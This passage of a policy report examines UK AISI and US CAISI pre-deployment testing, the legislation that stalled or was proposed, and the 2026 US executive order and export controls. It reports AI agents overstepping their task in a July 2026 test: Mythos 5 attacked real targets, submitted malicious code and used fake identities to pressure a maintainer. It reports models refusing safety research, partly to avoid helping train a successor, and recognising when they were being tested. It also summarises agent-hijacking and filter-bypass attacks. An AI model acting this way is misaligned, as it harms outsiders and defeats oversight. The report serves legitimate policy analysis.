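The institute reports its findings privately to the company, ideally with enough detail for engineers to reproduce each problem. The company can then retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who may use it or release it unchanged. No British law requires it to act on the findings. UK AISI may later post a summary, and the company may describe the test in its system card, a safety document that accompanies a new model. Both have good reason to leave out working attacks and details about weapons, but these omissions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the company dealt with what the testers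 found.

### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together. Late that year they published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tasks and compared the new model with the best of several existing ones. These were some of the results:

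| Task (institute) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

In the last row, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the best result that humans had achieved. On the cyber challenges, o1 did much better than earlier models on the American set but worse than them on the British one. An official who had only one of these results could have misjudged whether the model was a step forward.

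The safeguard tests gave the clearest warning. The American team usually bypassed Claude's built-in protections with attack prompts that were mostly already public, and the British team did so routinely with a mix of public and private prompts. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and they did not declare either model safe or unsafe. Anthropic released its model four weeks before the joint report appeared, and OpenAI released o1 about two weeks before. The tests could inform the companies' release decisions, but the public could read the results only after the models were released.

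### Longer attacks and tests of conduct in 2026

By 2026 the institute's cyber tests had become much harder. It built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an agent must carry out a whole attack without step-by-step guidance. One range simulates a corporate network, and its 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for an earlier version. The model also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. The ranges had no active defenders, so the results overstate what the model could do against a well-guarded network.

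UK AISI also tested four frontier models for sabotage, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The testers had each model act as a coding assistant inside an AI company and gave it safety research to do. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but the pre-release model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused the work, sometimes because they objected to the direction of the research or to helping train a successor. The pre-release model mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could distinguish tests from real use. The absence of confirmed sabotage is therefore less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

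### What companies have changed

The best evidence that testing changes products concerns safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, and the companies themselves have described some fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering changes or further training of its filters. Anthropic said at the time that an attack found by government testers had prompted it to restructure part of its safeguards.

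These accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, although the companies also admit that their original safeguards had failed. The accounts show that officials with deep access can improve a product, but not that they can influence the decision to release it. A law might give them that influence.

### Late, short and refused access

Companies have been inconsistent about giving the institute access to their models. According to Haven, by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had honoured their 2023 pledge, and OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". In 2025 Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an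 open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

In the most serious interruption, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US agencies had tested them, Politico reported on 24 September 2026. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1, Stan reports. Two days before the Politico report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

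The administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had no legal way to respond in the meantime. Its agreements were with companies, which had stronger reasons to please Washington than London.

### The July 2026 incident

Government testing can also cause harm. In late July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing in a routine cyber evaluation took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

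To compare an old cyber range with a new one, the institute ran seven models through them 122 times in total. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. An agent went beyond the task in ten runs, and UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs.

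In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them had depended on human vigilance.

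UK AISI accepted part of the blame. Errors in some task instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed by the intended route. Nobody had told the agent not to interfere with outsiders, and no system monitored the runs in real time. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reassessed that risk quickly enough as models improved.

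Poor instructions do not explain all of the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. In October UK AISI (2026) published a second inquiry, which replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

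The incident shows a risk inherent in this kind of programme. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers need a more dangerous version than the public will get and a fairly realistic environment. They should therefore protect outsiders by containing the model as carefully as they would expect a developer to. UK AISI has since required staff to justify any use of the open internet, begun adding live monitoring and introduced checks that tasks are solvable. It also notified GitHub, whose platform the agent had used, planned an outside review by METR, and published its first account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Much of this was voluntary. A law giving the institute power over companies could sensibly impose duties on the institute too.

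### The promised bill

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation when it set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers.

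This would have been a clear case of codification, but the bill did not appear. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill for a later session that would also cover AI and copyright, over which the government was already in a bitter dispute with artists and publishers. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

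That month ministers began trying another approach. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures, and UK AISI set out the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed. At about the same time the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

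Such a power could close the gap in UK AISI's access, though it would be part of a cybersecurity law, not the dedicated frontier AI law that Labour promised. The power was not in force when MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published their report on 18 November. They found gaps in access to models, incident reporting, controls on internal use, independent checks of safety claims and whistleblower protection. The committee can only press ministers to act.

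### Why the law was delayed

One explanation is that voluntary access made a law seem unnecessary, though no minister has publicly given successful voluntary testing as the reason for shelving the bill. Ministers could point to a respected institute that already had access to many of the most important models, so delay did little visible harm. That would be a mild form of forestalling. But the arrangement was already running when Labour made its promise, and Kyle wanted to base the law on the agreements, not use them as a substitute for it.

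The case for economic and diplomatic motives is stronger. The Guardian's sources said ministers feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies, and the delay came as a new US administration was attacking foreign regulation of American technology. In the same month, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The sources were anonymous, and the copyright dispute gave ministers another reason to wait, but the sources' account fits the timing.

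The events of autumn 2026 partly test whether reliable access had been holding back a law. If it had, losing access should have revived interest in one, and the government did propose inspection powers within weeks of the American request. But by then Washington had restored access, and the July incident and several break-ins by OpenAI's agents had also occurred. Officials may even have started drafting the clause before any of the September events. The sequence suggests that ministers learned how fragile voluntary access was, but it does not establish that this, rather than the break-ins, changed their minds.

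Voluntary testing probably made it easier to delay the bill without being the main cause of the delay. It also gave Britain people who know how to test a model, and the country would need them to use a new legal power.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest British initiative is also voluntary, and the government does not run it. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, to consider whether they could agree on principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and published the result on 4 December.

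The ten Dumfries House Principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, caution with frontier AI, and human accountability. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". They give UK AISI no new access and set no pass-or-fail test for companies.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Ditchley drafted the framework. The headline credits the UK with securing the pledges, and the article calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Ditchley describes people from these companies only as contributors, and Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

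The government took part but did not run the process. D'Cruz (2026) confirms in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* that its representatives attended the September summit, and Faisal names the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, among them. The King does not make government policy, and there is no public sign that ministers wrote the principles or adopted them as policy. The inspection clause came about seven weeks before the principles were published, so the published text cannot have prompted it. Any effect on regulation would have to come later, for example if ministers or companies cited the principles in the debate over a frontier AI bill.

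## Testing agreements between US developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Like its British counterpart, CAISI has no legal right to examine a company's models, so it depends on written agreements with developers. Two developers signed agreements in August 2024, and five had agreements by May 2026. A month later one of the five, OpenAI, proposed that Congress make CAISI's tests compulsory.

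### How the agreements changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which were memoranda of understanding. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

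In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and gave it a new mandate. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government, seek voluntary agreements with developers, and focus its tests on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to compare American and foreign models, look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones, and oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments.

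The pre-deployment testing programme grew despite this. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST also disclosed there that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* confirms that those partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Amazon, which had signed the White House pledges, appeared in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement.

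The stated purpose also changed. In 2024 NIST spoke of improving the models' safety. By 2026 it wanted the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition.

### Public and private terms

NIST has described the agreements in press releases without publishing the texts. Its announcements answer some questions about the terms and leave others open:

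| Subject | What NIST has announced | What it has not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | CAISI can evaluate models before the public can use them | How early, for how long, and whether a company must submit every major model |
| Access after release | CAISI can carry out further tests and research | Whether an updated model needs a new test |
| Reduced safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards weakened or removed | Whether they have to |
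| Classified work | The agreements support testing in classified environments | How much of the results a company's staff may see |
| Feedback | The two sides share information, and companies may improve their products | Which findings call for action, and how soon |
| Confidentiality | No terms | How each side protects the other's secrets, and what CAISI may publish |
| Withdrawal | No terms | How a company can leave, and with how much notice |

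Officials from other agencies may join an evaluation. They also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

Haven pointed out in 2024 that the announcement of the first agreements did not mention enforcement or any consequence for a company that ignored a bad test result. NIST's 2026 announcement did not mention them either. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can presumably stop submitting models, and no published term would penalise it.

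The secrecy also makes the agreements' influence harder to trace. The Seoul pledges are public, so anyone can compare them with California's SB 53, but outsiders cannot check whether a federal bill copies an unpublished clause from the agreements.

### What CAISI's tests have found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. It has published only a few, including the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that it ran jointly with Britain.

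In January 2025 the institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, with an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but a new one that expert testers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Testing the agent against only the known attacks, once each, would therefore have greatly understated the risk.

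CAISI's best-known evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which CAISI built privately. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

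The gap in security is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model. But CAISI was comparing American products with a Chinese rival's under a mandate to support American AI, so its choice of benchmarks deserves scrutiny. CAISI didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek for the evaluation, because the company publishes its model weights and CAISI could run the models itself.

The agreements mattered more for finding flaws in American products. In September 2025 OpenAI described two weaknesses that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the weaknesses useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but CAISI's testers combined them with an agent hijacking attack and succeeded about half the time. A real attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user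 on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had patched a flaw that let government testers get past its filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material.

The companies chose to disclose these accounts and may have kept less flattering ones private. The OpenAI case is still persuasive because CAISI's testers proved the company's engineers wrong about a product that customers would use.

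### A small budget and a disputed chain of command

CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Hiring is the main difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that running a finished model for a test is fairly cheap compared with training one, but the experts who can design the test are scarce and companies pay them far more. Haven wrote in 2024 that private AI researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year, so ten such salaries would take up nearly all of CAISI's budget. Classified testing also needs secure computers, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes as a substantial purchase.

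CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been CAISI's acting director since then.

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials thought the June order, which created a voluntary framework for early government access to models, gave another group work CAISI was already doing.

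Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 30 June. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he called NIST's experts a "trusted" resource for American developers and praised CAISI's published research on Chinese models. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish where possible (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). There is a good case for keeping some results secret, but a complete halt to publication also hides methods and general findings. CAISI had published these before without revealing a working attack on an unfixed product.

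In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in the article carried by ABC News, that by November officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

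CAISI also had a new name by then, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### Proposals to put CAISI into law

In April 2024, before any company had signed an agreement, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would have made the US AI Safety Institute permanent by establishing it in law. The agreements therefore cannot have inspired the idea, although they later gave supporters a working programme to defend.

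Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 includes text from a new version of that Senate bill. The draft would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, who would oversee evaluations of American and competitors' AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors published it for comment, as Rep. Obernolte's office explained in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). In early December they had still not introduced it as a whole. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

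Obernolte also has a separate bill solely on CAISI. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, and it was then awaiting action by the full House, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on specialist technical staff. The unanimous vote shows that members of both parties wanted a permanent CAISI, but they postponed the decisions about money and staff that would determine how many models it can test.

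In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the Great American AI Act, according to Rep. Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require safety frameworks, provide for independent assessment and create enforcement powers. The advocacy group ARI considered it better than the June draft but still in need of major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

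In August, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A month later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation that included federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

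In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make AI testing compulsory and assign it to the Department of Energy rather than CAISI.

### What OpenAI's blueprint would require

OpenAI published the most detailed plan for CAISI, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. The blueprint, which is also the source of the "reverse federalism" plan, describes CAISI's existing tests as one of the "building blocks" of a federal system and argues that voluntary commitments are no longer enough. OpenAI had taken part in a voluntary programme since 2024 and was therefore asking for that programme to be written into law.

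The blueprint is a company proposal with no legal force. The Institute for Security and Technology went through it provision by provision to see what would actually bind a developer. The main duties, and the choices that would remain open, are these:

| Subject | What companies would have to do | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Submit the most capable models to CAISI | Whether to release a model after a bad result |
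| CAISI's findings | Publish them and explain their response | Whether to make the changes CAISI recommends |
| Late tests | Wait until a deadline set in law | They could then release the model without penalty |
| Technical assessments | Undergo periodic reviews by assessors that CAISI certifies | The thresholds and methods, which do not yet exist |
| Compliance audits | Hire an independent auditor every year | How to keep an auditor independent of the company that pays it |
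| Safety reports | Publish frameworks and reports on severe risks | What to withhold for security or as a trade secret |

The testing duty would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could then "recommend mitigations" but could not approve or block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that this makes a supposedly mandatory test closer to an advisory one. It accepts that there are good reasons not to let one government office decide which models people may use, and that publicity and legal liability may be enough to manage most risks. Publicity and liability are weakest against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo the harm.

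The deadline is a more serious flaw. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the company could release the model untested, so the rule would weaken as CAISI's workload grew. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it must test, or extending a missed deadline for a limited time. On a budget of $10 million, or even $20 million, CAISI would probably miss deadlines often.

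The blueprint would have federal law displace the state laws once the new federal system was in place, but many of the tests and assessors that system needs do not exist. If Congress displaced the state laws before that system was ready, companies could spend years under neither set of rules.

The five companies already let CAISI test their models, so a legal duty to do so might change little for them, but the duty to publish could make a real difference. No public term of the present agreements obliges a company to disclose what CAISI found, and CAISI itself has stopped publishing. The blueprint would oblige the company to disclose both the findings and its response. It would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would put commercial pressure on any developer that wants government customers.

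Eight days later Anthropic published a stricter plan, modelled on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. The two companies had signed their first agreements with the institute at the same time and then asked Congress for very different laws, so taking part in CAISI's programme does not seem to commit a company to supporting weak regulation.

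### Who writes the tests

CAISI and the companies also develop testing methods together, and those methods may later determine how a law is interpreted. Microsoft's agreement covers shared datasets, procedures and frameworks for testing how models fail or can be misused, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that CAISI work with developers to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development, and rely partly on measurements the developers supply.

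The Institute for Security and Technology regards this as the industry's most lasting source of influence, more lasting than the wording of a statute. If Congress required safeguards for any model that passed a certain test, whoever designed the test would largely decide which models needed them. Industry could strongly influence that design even if CAISI wrote the final version.

This is only a risk so far, because no American law makes a CAISI test the legal standard for a frontier model. But in 2025 OpenAI asked California for an exemption from state rules, and the exemption would have given the testing agreements legal effect.

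One argument for joint work is that officials cannot learn to test frontier models from published papers alone. They need access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and people who understand how companies build them. The companies need the government too. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and the agencies they work with. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent support this argument, because CAISI's testers found an attack route that OpenAI's engineers had dismissed.

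The argument for these agreements is stronger for giving the government access to models than for having companies help write the tests. CAISI built private benchmarks for its DeepSeek evaluation without DeepSeek's help, and its hijacking study improved on a public set of tasks. A law could also compel access, as President Biden's order did by requiring companies to report their own test results. The government needs companies' advice on how their models work, but it does not have to let them choose the tests or the passing score.

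The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that some industry input is unavoidable and proposes three controls: CAISI should publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. It also suggests that government staff could do the assessments, since there are only about five frontier developers. That would avoid the conflict of interest when a company pays its own assessor, but it would require a much larger CAISI.

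The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would rather create a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outside assessors they choose. CAISI's evaluations are an exception, but the public cannot use them to check a company's claims while CAISI publishes nothing. Outside experts also cannot see, before Congress writes a test into law, whether CAISI has adopted that test from a developer who prefers it.

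## The June 2026 executive order and government influence over model releases

CAISI's agreements let officials test a model before its release but gave them no say over the release. In June 2026 the US government began to influence releases directly. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. Later that month the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own at the government's request. Officials did not finish the framework until the end of July, so neither event took place under it.

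### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was good at finding flaws in software and whose abilities the company believed could "reshape cybersecurity". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that this skill could help a hospital or bank repair its systems, or help an attacker shut them down. Anthropic also formed Project Glasswing with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to secure the world's most critical software. Fortune (2026) reports that soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives.

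Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration. In February the Department of Defense had designated it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. This history makes it harder to tell whether the government's later actions against Anthropic were about security.

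The White House first dealt with Mythos through an informal request to Anthropic about the model's deployment, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. No law backed the request, so the company could in theory have ignored it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Officials disagreed about what to do next. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that by mid-May they were considering government vetting of new models and debating a bigger role for the intelligence agencies. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next day. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft order already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

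Trump cancelled the ceremony and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had spoken since the previous night to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI chief in March.

The president signed a revised order 12 days later. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The signed order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies had to consult. Sacks dropped his opposition after the cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center. What the three men told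 the president is not public, but the calls, the cancellation and the shorter review that followed are fairly good evidence that industry figures weakened the programme before it began.

### What the order set up

The Federal Register published *Executive Order 14409* (2026) under the title "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce two things.

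One part of the order was a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of a model's ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, has only a consultative role in the wider process. The officials who wanted the intelligence agencies to have more influence therefore largely succeeded.

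These tests cover only some of the dangers. Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The other product was the voluntary framework, which has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
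3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will have early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access lasts or specify when anyone else may use the model. In principle, a developer and the government could agree to limit release to those partners indefinitely.

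The order also leaves open what happens if officials find a danger or run out of time. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might face legal and financial retaliation.

Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(a) preserves any power that agencies already have by law. The order therefore gave officials no new way to block a release, but they could still use any existing legal power to do so.

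Supporters of the order see it as standardising what companies were already doing. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, traces the framework to schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives trusted defenders access to a model before its wide release. Project Glasswing had a similar purpose. If this account is right, the government added a role for itself to an existing company practice but has not yet made the practice a legal duty.

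The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes a possible route from there to binding rules. It argues that the no-licensing clause ruled out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But any mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous capability, and the order directed officials to build one.

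### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), when a user asked a question Fable 5 was not allowed to answer, either an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it or the user got no answer.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy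 filed in a later lawsuit over government records. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

The government then eased the restrictions in stages. It first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5, without publishing their names or how it chose them. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

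The government apparently acted on a tip from another company, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies as Amazon. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Transformer adds that the decision was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold.

Commerce relied on an existing power to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in how Commerce used it. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but its letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military use the models made possible. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential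 to national security.

A more basic difficulty is that using an AI model over the internet may not be an export. Under the regulations, a company in the United States can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner there. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

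Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner the program as this kind of export. The administration also weakened its position in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

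### GPT-5.6 and the releases that followed

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of a model without any such order. It had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release the model only to a few trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

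| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement under export law | Asked for a limited launch |
| Timing | Three days after Fable 5's public release | Before general release |
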